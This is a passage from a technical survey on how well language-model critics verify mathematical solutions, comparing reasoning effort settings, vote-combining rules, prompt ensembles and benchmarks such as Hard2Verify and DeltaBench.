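A better estimate would require testing one critic model with its reasoning switched on and off, recording which problems it solves in each mode, and scoring it separately on flawed solutions with right final answers and those with wrong ones. The model would also have to judge each solution twice, once after committing to its own answer and once after being told not to solve the problem. Existing models and benchmarks are enough to make all of these measurements.

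## How accuracy changes when one critic reasons for longer

Many reasoning-trained models have a setting for how much they reason. Comparing one model's verdicts at different settings keeps its training and knowledge fixed, unlike comparing a chat model with a reasoning-trained model. But this comparison doesn't show whether the model uses the extra reasoning to solve the problem or to check the solution's steps.

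### How researchers set the budget

The simplest way to control roughly how much a model reasons is an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high. The setting doesn't control how the model uses the extra reasoning. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026), a study of whether AI services deliver the effort level that customers pay for, found that the extra reasoning at high effort went into checking each step, searching through more candidate answers, or just filling the available space, depending on the model. Levels also differ between companies, so "high" on one model is not the same budget as "high" on another.

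A token cap limits how long a critic can reason. Pandit and colleagues allowed 32,000 output tokens per critique on Hard2Verify, and Mahdavi and colleagues allowed 100,000 in their tests. The lower cap could cut off many critiques of hard problems, since gpt-oss-120b wrote about 32,500 tokens on average in one of the tests by Mahdavi and colleagues. A critique that reaches the cap may have no verdict, and researchers must then either count it as wrong or run it again.

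Researchers can also force a model to continue after it has finished. Khalifa and colleagues did this by adding a short phrase to the end of a critique. They used "Let me double check", then "Let's verify again", then "Did I miss something?", for up to four rounds of reasoning in all. They varied the phrase because reusing it made the model repeat its previous round.

### Low and high effort on Hard2Verify

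Pandit and colleagues ran three critics at low, medium and high reasoning effort and asked them to label every step. All three did considerably better at high effort.

| Critic (October 2025) | Balanced F1, steps, low → high effort | Catch rate, low effort (estimated) | Catch rate, high effort | Acceptance rate, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59.7 → 70.9 | 43–46 | 57.3 | 93.1 |
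| gpt-oss-120b | 61.5 → 74.6 | 44–48 | 61.7 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5 | About 76.4 → 85.8 | 62–70 | 78.7 | 94.4 |

The paper gives GPT-5's improvement as 12.3% in relative terms, which implies the low-effort score of about 76.4. It lists catch and acceptance rates only for the highest effort, so it doesn't show directly which of them moved. The balanced F1 formula allows an estimate, because if F is the score and b is the acceptance rate, the catch rate a must be:

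a = Fb / (2b − F)

At their highest settings, all 23 critics that wrote critiques accepted at least 84% of sound steps. The estimates in the table assume that the three models also accepted 84% to 100% of sound steps at low effort. If so, gpt-oss-120b caught at most 48% of flawed steps at low effort, compared with 62% at high effort. It could have caught 62% at low effort only if it had accepted about 61% of sound steps, far fewer than any of the 23 critics accepted at their highest settings. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from catching more errors.

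Reasoning effort mattered more than size for the two gpt-oss models. At low effort they scored within 2 points of each other, while the smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort by more than 9 points. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort critiques did not bring the smaller model close to its high-effort score. Pandit and colleagues suggest this is because steps have to be checked in order, so spending longer on each step helps more than making several rushed judgements.

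### Forcing a critic to check again

Khalifa and colleagues tested forced re-checking on 200 Omni-MATH cases from ProcessBench in April 2025. They compared ThinkPRM-14B with its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was prompted without further training. Both models got the same re-checking phrases. The usual limit was 8,192 tokens per round, so four rounds would allow about 32,000.

ThinkPRM made better use of the additional reasoning than the prompted model, whose F1 fell beyond 16,000 tokens, or about two full rounds. At equal budgets, ThinkPRM outperformed the prompted model by 7.2%. It also scored 15 F1 points higher than the discriminative scorer, which was trained from the same base and has no adjustable budget. The exact size of the 7.2% advantage is uncertain because there were only 200 cases. The team also didn't try to find the best phrases, and other wording might change the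 curves.

More checking can reduce accuracy because it gives the critic a chance to abandon a right verdict as well as to correct a wrong one. Suppose a share p of its verdicts are right before the extra round. The round corrects a share f of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share b of the right ones:

accuracy after the extra round = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a critic is right 80% of the time and corrects 30% of its mistakes when it checks again. If it also reverses 5% of its right verdicts, its accuracy rises to 82%, but if it reverses 10%, its accuracy falls to 78%. A critic that starts out mostly right has few mistakes left to correct, so reversing even a small share of its right verdicts can outweigh the benefit. The study doesn't report either rate, so this is only a possible explanation for the prompted model's decline.

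An extra round may also change nothing. In its critique of the block with a missing corner, ThinkPRM labels all four steps as correct, then adds unprompted that a cut can sometimes change the surface area. It keeps its verdict without doing any new calculation, so the added text uses up budget without testing the solution.

### Cases where higher effort changed little

In April 2026, Naik and colleagues found no such clear benefit for the strongest models. They ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at both low and high effort, and Gemini at low effort was the most accurate critic on average. Higher effort did make every model's verdicts more repeatable, significantly raising the share of proofs on which three verdicts agreed.

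The result doesn't show that longer reasoning made the critics worse at mathematics. The averages include the strict GIMO prompt, which hurt GPT-5.2 at high effort the most. A critic told to find every fault may find more to object to when it reasons for longer. On a separate set of 200 proofs that the team used to develop new prompts, GPT-5.2 at high effort was the best single critic. In a test on 400 proofs, high effort also improved the smaller open models' accuracy and repeatability.

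Repeatability and accuracy can move separately. If a critic accepts a particular proof with probability q each time, the chance that three verdicts agree is:

q³ + (1 − q)³

Suppose a critic accepts a proof with probability q on each independent run. Three runs all give the same verdict 52% of the time when q = 0.8 and about 86% of the time when q = 0.95. If the proof is flawed, the critic with q = 0.95 is more consistent but also wrong more often. High reasoning effort could therefore make a critic repeat the same mistake every time.

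Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave critics a reference solution and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human graders. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human decisions on 84.0% of 200 Olympiad proofs at both its default setting and high effort, although its reasoning rose from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof and the total cost from $7.07 to $28.61. The margin of error for Gemini is about ±5 points, so the test could have missed a small benefit. For gpt-oss-120b, agreement rose with effort from about 72% to 84%. Rejecting every proof would have given 71.5% agreement on the main test sample, so the model added little at its lowest setting.

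Studies of other grading tasks also found that the benefit of longer reasoning often levels off. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, a simpler version of the kappa used for Olympiad grades. GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.701 without reasoning to 0.760 at low effort and gained little at higher levels. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's rose from 0.713 at its minimal setting to 0.782 at medium and then stayed flat. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, but recovered at higher levels.

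In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), higher reasoning effort did not change judges' average scores, but it again made the scores more consistent. When GPT-5.6 Luna graded the same answer repeatedly, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. The judges worked from a rubric, so there may have been little left to discover by reasoning for longer. Neither study tested whether critics could find a wrong step in a mathematical solution, so both are weaker evidence on this question than the tests on proofs.

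### Why wrong critiques are often long

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's wrong verdicts on ProcessBench tended to come with longer critiques than its right ones. Wrong verdicts spiked at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens, just below the 8,192-token limit, and many of those critiques never finished. The failure to stop explains both their length and their error, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that shorter reasoning is better.

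Difficulty can produce the same pattern without any loops or cut-offs, because hard problems lead to both longer critiques and more mistakes. In an invented example, a critic judges equal numbers of easy and hard solutions:

| Solutions | Low effort: tokens, accuracy | High effort: tokens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 tokens, 90% | 2,000 tokens, 92% |
| Hard | 3,000 tokens, 50% | 7,000 tokens, 65% |

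At either effort setting, longer critiques are less accurate than shorter ones. Yet raising the effort makes critiques longer and improves accuracy on both groups. Comparing long and short critiques at one setting therefore doesn't show whether a larger budget would help. To find out, a developer would have to change the budget and test the same solutions again, as Pandit and colleagues did.

Uncertainty probably adds to the correlation, because a model that can't decide tends to keep trying new approaches, while one that finds a clear contradiction can stop. Longer reasoning can also directly cause a wrong verdict. In the critique of the continued fraction, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B would have reached the right verdict if it had stopped at the error it found.

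Training can reduce the number of overlong critiques. ThinkPRM wrote far fewer of them after training on 1,000 critiques that averaged 1,037 tokens, with a maximum of 3,669. But its better accuracy can't be attributed to length alone, because the training also taught it to give usable verdicts.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 204 competition proofs with two prompts. It averaged 8,587 tokens with the general prompt and 8,503 with the GIMO prompt. Its F1, which here combines the acceptance rate with the share of accepted proofs that are correct, rose from 30.9 with the general prompt to 69.3 with the GIMO prompt. Since the length barely changed, the instructions must account for the difference.

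### Models that reason longer than others

Giving one model a larger budget differs from choosing a model that naturally writes more. Mahdavi and colleagues had several models critique 429 competition proofs using the same basic prompt, and they report the average length of each model's critiques. The scores below come from a majority vote over five critiques.

| Critic (November 2025) | Average tokens | Acceptance rate | Accepted proofs that are correct | F1 |
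|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12,650 | 78.5 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12,437 | 88.9 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,150 | 91.1 | 39.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, further trained as a critic | 4,644 | 66.2 | 73.7 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, with a marking scheme | 6,672 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 79.9 |

Length is a poor guide when choosing between models. GLM-4.5-Air wrote twice as much as Qwen3-30B-A3B but scored less than 3 points higher, and it scored 18 points lower than gpt-oss-120b, which wrote about as much.

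After its further training, the Qwen model wrote a quarter less and scored 15 points higher. This reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts and did not penalize length. But the model may have become stricter more than it improved at mathematics. On solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, it accepted 67% of those with a correct answer before the training and only 17% afterwards. Among the solutions it accepted, the share with a correct answer barely changed, from 60% to 63%.

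A marking scheme roughly halved the length of gpt-oss-120b's critiques and slightly improved its score. On the 19 hard problems, giving it the expected answer cut the average length from about 32,500 tokens to 16,800. This suggests that, without the answer, it may have spent much of its reasoning working the answer out. Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, wrote more on those problems when given the answer, 10,200 tokens compared with 8,600.

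### Matching the budget to the problem

Extra reasoning should help most with solutions that are neither very easy nor far beyond the critic. A short critique is enough to catch an obvious error, and a critic that can't follow an argument may gain nothing from reasoning about it for longer. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* uses a similar idea to detect whether a service has secretly lowered a model's reasoning effort. Its test problems are just hard enough that the model starts to fail at low effort but still succeeds at the level the customer paid for. The useful range of difficulty could be different for criticism, because the model in these tests solves problems rather than judging solutions.

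The evidence on critics is indirect. Khalifa and colleagues used ThinkPRM and the discriminative scorer to choose among solutions, and found that ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly on the harder problems. They suggest giving critics a larger budget for such problems, but their experiment compared two critics without varying either one's budget. Testing one critic at several effort levels on easy, medium and hard solutions would answer the question more directly.

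In practice, the critic itself often has to judge the difficulty. Grayzel left Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at their default settings because these models already regulate their own reasoning. A developer could also start with low effort and increase it only when the first critique is uncertain or has no verdict. But this would miss flawed proofs that the critic confidently accepts, because nothing would trigger a closer look.

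A critic's accuracy may depend as much on what it is checking for as on how long it reasons. Nie and colleagues compared how well gpt-oss-120b judged whole research-level proofs with how well it judged one suspected error at a time. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random flawed item as more suspect than a random sound one, was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for individual suspected errors. It may therefore be better to use some of a larger reasoning budget to find specific suspected errors and test each one than to extend a general review.

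## Running several critiques and combining their verdicts

Instead of paying for one long critique, a developer can run several separate critiques of the same solution. The developer then needs a rule for turning the separate verdicts into one:

- A majority vote rejects the solution if more than half of the critiques object.
- The any-objection rule, which Huang and colleagues call pessimistic verification, rejects it if at least one critique objects.
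- A threshold rule rejects it if at least k of the n critiques object. The any-objection rule is the case k = 1.

### The arithmetic for independent critiques

Suppose each critique objects to a solution with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least k objections is:

P(at least k of n object) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i critiques out of n, and p is a single critique's catch rate if the solution is flawed and its false-alarm rate if the solution is sound. The table uses an invented critic with a catch rate of 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

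| Rule for rejecting a solution | Flawed solutions caught | Sound solutions rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critique objects, out of one | 40% | 10% | 55 |
| At least three of five object (majority) | 32% | 1% | 48 |
| At least two of five object | 66% | 8% | 77 |
| Any of five objects | 92% | 41% | 72 |

A majority vote makes this critic worse at finding errors, because usually only a minority of the critiques notice a given error. The any-objection rule misses an error only if all five critiques miss it, which happens about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). But a sound solution has to pass all five critiques, and only about 59% of sound solutions would (0.9⁵).

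Adding critiques doesn't fix either problem. Under a majority vote, the catch rate approaches 100% if a single critique catches more than half of the errors, and zero if it catches fewer. Under the any-objection rule, more critiques produce more false alarms. Adding critiques does improve both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate if the share of objections needed to reject a solution is set between the rates at which a single critique objects to sound and to flawed solutions. With 20 critiques and a threshold of five objections, this critic would catch 95% of flawed solutions and reject 4% of sound ones. A developer needs some reliably labelled solutions to set such a threshold.

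Majority voting did help QwQ-32B-Preview on ProcessBench, but each vote there was for the position of the first error. The right position could win with less than half of the votes, because it only had to be more common than any other answer.

### Shared blind spots

Critiques by the same model are not independent in the way the table assumes, because some errors are harder for that model to see than others. Suppose the critic still catches 40% of errors on average, but it catches half of them 80% of the time and never notices the rest. Suppose also that its false alarms all come from one sound solution in eight, which it rejects 80% of the time. The averages for a single critique are unchanged, but the results for five critiques are very different:

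| Rule, with five critiques | Flawed solutions caught, independent → shared mistakes | Sound solutions rejected, independent → shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority objects | 32% → 47% | 1% → 12% |
| At least two object | 66% → 50% | 8% → 12% |
| Any objects | 92% → 50% | 41% → 12% |

All three rules now give nearly the same result, and none can catch more than half of the flawed solutions, however many critiques the developer runs. Each rule also loses its main strength. The any-objection rule no longer finds most errors, and the majority vote no longer removes most false alarms. The majority vote does catch more errors than before, but only because the errors the critic can detect now show up in most of its critiques.

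Using different models does not necessarily solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of nine models from seven families provides. The formula, borrowed from survey statistics, is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes. On one set of 1,000 items, k was 9 and φ was 0.391, so the models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

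The task in these items was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the label was the majority opinion of 100 people. Some of the shared "mistakes" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, and the figure of two votes may not hold for mathematics.

Barkallah and colleagues found a clearer case in mathematics. They had GPT-5.5 review a small sample of 16 research-level proofs, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One ordinary review found 54% of the errors. Two independent reviews would have found 79% between them, but repeating the review found almost no new errors, so the reviews evidently kept missing the same ones. When the model instead checked each proof as a set of self-contained claims, one run found 66% of the errors and repeated runs raised this to 71%.

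### Why majority votes failed on Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues tested majority voting with gpt-oss-20b at the low effort setting. They generated 32 critiques of each solution, repeatedly drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took the majority label for each step. The balanced F1 barely changed from the 59.7 of a single critique and stayed well below the score of one high-effort critique.

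At low effort the model probably caught less than half of the flawed steps, and a majority vote can't be expected to raise a catch rate below one half. This is a simpler explanation than the team's, which was that steps have to be checked in order. If the critiques had been independent and every error equally easy to catch, a majority vote of 15 would have reduced a catch rate of 45% to about 35%, and the balanced F1 would have fallen to around 51. It stayed roughly level, which suggests that the critiques mostly agreed about which steps were wrong.

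The sequential explanation of why higher effort works may still be right. But the experiment tested only one rule for combining verdicts, so it is not evidence that separate critiques are useless. Barkallah and colleagues found that pooling every objection let GPT-5.4 mini catch most flawed steps on the same benchmark.

### Rejecting on any objection

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on 300 graded Olympiad proofs. Adding more critiques barely changed the balanced F1 under majority voting but steadily improved it under the any-objection rule. They also tested a version that uses less compute, which they call progressive. It checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Each check of a part also includes the full proof for context.

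| Critic (November 2025) | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 78 | 2,976 |
| GPT-5-mini | Any objection in 12 checks | 87 | 35,676 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 85 | 7,147 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One check | 52 | 3,089 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Any objection in 12 checks | 77 | 40,667 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 79 | 11,680 |

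The token counts weight each input token at one eighth of an output token because input tokens are cheaper. For GPT-5-mini, repeated checks also improved accuracy more per token than a higher effort setting did. Hard2Verify found the opposite for gpt-oss-20b, probably in large part because it used a different rule.

False alarms were far less common than independence would predict. GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of the proofs graded sound in a single check, so only 38% of them would have passed 12 independent checks. But a balanced F1 of 87 requires accepting at least 76%, so the objections must have been concentrated on the same few proofs. Some of those proofs probably contained real errors, which can draw an objection in every run. When the team reviewed 20 of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms under the progressive method, 10 identified critical errors that the human graders had missed.

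Checking a proof in smaller pieces can make a critic reject more correct proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b divide each proof into steps, judge every step separately and reject the proof if any step failed. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 74% to 89%, but the critic accepted only 36% of correct proofs, down from 79%. Even occasional false alarms add up over many steps. A critic that wrongly rejects one sound step in ten would pass only 35% of sound ten-step proofs, if its mistakes were independent. Huang and colleagues' prompts may have avoided some false alarms by telling the critic to tolerate minor errors that are easy to fix.

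### Varying the prompt

Naik and colleagues asked whether small models miss errors because they lack the mathematical ability or because a general prompt doesn't make them use it. They noticed two common failures in gpt-oss-120b's critiques. The model sometimes repeated a proof's faulty argument and approved it, or filled in a missing justification without reporting the gap.

The team then used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search for prompts that would prevent these failures. The search used 140 flawed proofs. GPT-5 Mini had described the errors in these proofs using a correct proof and a marking scheme. A prompt got credit for a proof only if the critic's objection matched the described error.

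The search produced 12 prompts. For all but 3 of the 140 errors, at least one of them led gpt-oss-120b to the right objection. (The paper's introduction says all but 5.) One prompt tells the critic to look for counterexamples to the proof's lemmas, and another tells it to treat every claim as false until convinced. A third asks what repairs the proof would need, which uses the model's habit of filling gaps to find them. No single prompt was enough, since even the most sceptical one led the model to only 108 of the errors.

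The result of 137 out of 140 is an optimistic measure of accuracy because the search refined the prompts on those same proofs. It also doesn't count false alarms. Across all 1,000 proofs, single prompts rejected up to 37.3% of the correct ones, so rejecting a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts rejects it would wrongly reject at least that many.

A second search therefore looked for a combination that also accepted correct proofs. The resulting ensemble runs a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each. It accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 critiques approve, so five objections are enough to reject one. Naik and colleagues report that the ensemble raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%, although their figures for Qwen3.5-35B on one collection show a slightly larger rise, from 75.5% to 85.2%. On the collection used for the search, gpt-oss-120b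 with the ensemble missed 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. Those figures include the 200 proofs used to guide the search, but the gains also appeared on two other collections and with models not used in the search.

### What variety adds

Repeating a prompt gives a better estimate of how often it leads to an objection, but it can't reveal errors the critic never notices with that prompt. Suppose two kinds of error are equally common. One prompt catches the first kind 80% of the time and never the second, and another prompt does the reverse. Under the any-objection rule, four runs of either prompt catch just under 50% of all errors, while two runs of each catch 96%.

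In the primes problem, for example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct might approve GPT-4o's false claim about odd numbers on every additional run of the same prompt. Telling the critic to look for a counterexample to each claim could lead it to try 2 + 2.

Naik and colleagues compared an ensemble of varied prompts with 12 runs of their best single prompt, using whichever threshold worked best for the repeated runs. The ensemble was more accurate for both models, and its verdicts were more repeatable. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt worked no better than an ordinary prompt, so the benefit seems to depend on running the checks separately.

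Combining different models has been less useful so far. Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the verdicts of different models to choose the best of eight proofs, and the mixture generally did no better than its strongest member. The exception was a mixture that included a small model trained on proofs from the same collection. A weaker model may add new mistakes without catching anything the strongest one missed, whereas a new prompt changes what a strong model checks for.

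### Ranking proofs and comparing critiques

Averaging the verdicts of repeated critiques is more useful for ranking proofs than taking a majority vote. If 5% of critiques object to one proof and 30% object to another, a majority vote accepts both, but the average verdict favours the first. Mahdavi and colleagues found that choosing proofs by average verdict improved with up to about 32 critiques per proof and then levelled off. By that point the average measures the critic's opinion fairly precisely, and more critiques can't correct that opinion if it is wrong.

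Critiquing every proof 32 times takes a lot of computation, so the team first narrowed the field with a knockout tournament in which the model compared proofs in pairs. On one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, gpt-oss-120b wrote 256 proofs, the tournament reduced them to 16, and each of those received 32 critiques, for a total of 512 instead of 8,192. The method chose a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without this additional computation never did. One problem is too little evidence to say how well the method works in general.

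In the same paper, the model compares several critiques of a proof and chooses the best one instead of counting votes, so a specific, checkable objection can outweigh several approvals. The team used this method because at least one critique in a group often found the mistake, even when the others approved the proof. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 46% to 54%, while the acceptance rate for correct proofs fell from 99% to 91%.

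Taking the majority verdict of five critiques did not make GPT-5, a much stronger critic, reliable on hard problems. All 48 of the gpt-oss-120b proofs it judged contained critical errors, but it accepted seven.

### Five clean reviews in an Olympiad pipeline

Systems that write proofs can use repeated critiques to decide when to stop. The review-and-revise system in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* accepts a proof only if it passes five reviews. With the invented rates used earlier, this any-objection rule would pass 59% of sound proofs and 8% of flawed ones.

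False alarms do less harm here than in a test of critics, because the model can revise a rejected proof and submit it again. An optional step rechecks each objection and deletes mistaken ones. But resubmission also gives flawed proofs more chances to pass. If a proof had an 8% chance of passing each round and revision never fixed its error, it would have about a 57% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds. Five clean reviews are therefore weaker evidence that a proof is correct after many failed rounds than on a first attempt.

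With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. When each model instead chose the best of 32 of its own solutions, scores ranged from 21% to 38%. The improvement comes from the whole system, including the revisions. The developers did not measure the critic's accuracy or test other numbers of reviews, so it is unclear how much the rule of five contributed.

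Huang and colleagues varied the checking method in a similar loop with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On the same six problems, the model earned 13 of 42 marks without the loop, 17 with 12 repeated checks per round and 22 with progressive checking. Progressive checking used about a quarter fewer tokens than repeated checks. Most of the difference between the two methods came from a single problem, on which the model scored 2 out of 7 with repeated checks and 6 with progressive checking.

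## Checking the long reasoning traces of other reasoning models

ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and OPV-Bench all give the critic finished solutions. Before writing a solution, a reasoning-trained model produces a reasoning trace, a long text in which it tries ideas, makes mistakes and corrects some of them. Checking a trace can tell a developer more than whether the final argument holds. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a study of panels of critics, suggests using such checks to improve a model's self-checking and reduce wasted tokens.

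### What a trace contains

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split 1,260 texts from three reasoning-trained models and two chat models into short statements, usually a sentence long, and linked each statement to the later ones that used, checked or contradicted it. QwQ-32B's traces for AIME 2024 problems averaged 456 statements, while ProcessBench solutions average five to nine steps. Gemini models did most of the splitting and linking, and judged which statements were correct. People checked only samples, so the percentages below are estimates.

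The reasoning-trained models checked intermediate statements about 19 times per trace and completed answers about 6 times. When a check led to an explicit correction, 84% of the new statements were right, compared with 64% of those they replaced. The corrections helped on average, but a model's decision to correct a statement was poor evidence that the statement had been wrong.

A model's comments on its own work are also only a rough guide for a critic. In the mathematics and science traces, 78% of the statements the model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 46% of those it commented on unfavourably. A critic that treated every statement the model doubted as an error would be wrong nearly half the time.

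Some false statements in a trace are assumptions made for the sake of argument. A proof by contradiction assumes a statement in order to refute it, and a search through cases assumes each possibility in turn. Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 of search through cases. The critic has to judge whether the reasoning from such an assumption is valid, not whether the assumption is true.

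Most real errors in the traces also had no visible effect on the answer. About 80% were in lines of work the model never used for a final answer. Another 6% fed into an answer that was still right, and 14% led to a wrong one. A developer who discarded every trace containing an error would therefore lose many with sound final arguments.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examined ten reasoning models and found that the fraction of failed steps in a trace predicted wrong answers better than its length did. When the researchers removed failed attempts from traces that had gone wrong, the models' accuracy rose substantially. An abandoned attempt may therefore mislead a model even if no later line refers to it, and a map of which statements depend on which would miss that influence.

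### When a later line withdraws the first error

Suppose a reasoning-trained model works on the cosine problem, which asks for the n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. An invented trace might go like this:

- Step 0: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos n° must equal cos 208°.
- Step 1: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos 208° = cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and n = 28.
- Step 2: But 208° is in the third quadrant, where cosine is negative, and cos 28° is positive. Step 1 must be wrong.
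- Step 3: The symmetry actually gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152°.
- Step 4: Therefore n = 152.

The first error is in step 1, which would be enough to reject a finished solution. Here, though, step 2 withdraws the error, and the final answer depends only on steps 0, 3 and 4, which are all sound. A critic could reasonably return 1 because that step contains a false statement, or −1 because the final argument is sound, but the usual scoring rule would count −1 as wrong.

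Researchers have dealt with this in different ways:

| Marking rule | Step 1 | Steps 2 to 4 | Result for the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error only | Flawed | Not marked | Rejected at step 1 |
| *Beyond the First Error* | Flawed | Correct | A separate label for each step |
| Instructions to critics from Wu and colleagues | Correct, because a later step repairs it | Correct | Accepted |

In *ExComm* (2026), a method for teams of AI agents, the critic must identify both where an error occurs and whether later steps recover from it. For the cosine trace, the correct answer would be "step 1, recovered". This is harder than finding the first error, so the critic also receives a reference solution.

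### DeltaBench

In February 2025, He, Li and colleagues released DeltaBench, the first large test of critics on long reasoning traces, in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* It contains 1,236 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 are for mathematics problems, 373 for programming, 154 for physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 for general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

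Marking every line would have taken too long, so GPT-4 grouped the lines into sections, each covering one subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a calculation. The traces average 16 sections. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates recorded whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful and whether it reflected on earlier work. They judged 27% of the sections redundant and found that about two-thirds of the reflections did not lead to a correct answer. Many reflections correct nothing, so this finding is consistent with the evidence that corrections usually help.

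Before annotation, the team used automatic checks to select traces that had probably gone wrong. DeltaBench therefore has few, if any, entirely sound traces. It mainly tests whether a critic can find the errors in a trace, and barely measures whether the critic would accept a sound one.

The critic must list every flawed section in a trace. Its score for that trace is the F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with flawed sections as the positives. The macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all traces. If sections 4 and 9 are flawed and a critic flags only section 4, its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its score is 67. If the critic flags only section 5, or flags nothing, it scores 0.

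| Critic (February 2025) | Kind | Flawed sections caught | Flagged sections that are flawed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Chat | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chat | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step scorer | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning-trained | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 32.3 | 28.1 | 27.3 |
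| o1-preview | Reasoning-trained | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | 30.1 | 28.6 | 26.7 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning-trained | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning-trained | 17.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 |

The ranking on DeltaBench nearly reverses the one on ProcessBench, where o1-mini had led GPT-4o by 26 points two months earlier. On DeltaBench, o1-mini trailed GPT-4o by 11 points and GPT-4-turbo by 21. DeltaBench's inclusion of programming and science does not explain the reversal, since on the mathematics traces alone GPT-4-turbo scored 37.6 and o1-mini 16.7.

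The reversal is much weaker between models with a shared base. DeepSeek-R1 scored about a point higher than DeepSeek-V3 overall. It scored 3 points lower in mathematics but 7 to 8 points higher in science and general reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, however, scored 10 points below Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In these comparisons, reasoning training did not bring the large gains seen on short solutions, but the results don't show that it generally makes a model worse at checking traces.

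### Possible reasons for the reversal

Length is part of the reason for the low scores. Critics did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and considerably worse on those of 4,000 to 7,000. Both chat models and reasoning-trained models did worse on the longer traces, so length alone can't explain why their ranking changed. Longer traces probably also come from harder problems, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

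A more likely reason is that the scoring favours critics that object often. GPT-4-turbo caught almost twice as many flawed sections as DeepSeek-R1, and its objections were correct only about 5 percentage points more often. Few traces in the benchmark are sound, so a critic loses little by flagging errors in every trace, but it scores zero on any flawed trace it approves. On a hypothetical trace with 3 flawed sections out of 16, a critic that flagged all 16 would score 32, more than DeepSeek-R1's average. The same critic would score zero on ProcessBench's balanced F1, because it would never accept a sound solution.

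The failures that He and colleagues analysed fit this explanation. They found that o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking often assumed that a trace was correct without examining it thoroughly. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to answer the original question instead of judging the trace. Khalifa and colleagues saw the same behaviour on short solutions. The analysis is less clear about GPT-4o, since He and colleagues describe it in one passage as worse than DeepSeek-R1 at following the instructions but report no such failures in another.

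Having to list every error might also put reasoning-trained models at a disadvantage, because they have to keep track of many possible faults while they reason. The models' ranking hardly changes when only the first error counts. GPT-4-turbo identified it in 57.0% of traces, GPT-4o in 36.9%, DeepSeek-V3 in 31.7% and DeepSeek-R1 in 29.9%. But these figures probably come from the same critiques, for which the models still had to look for every error. If so, they don't rule this explanation out.

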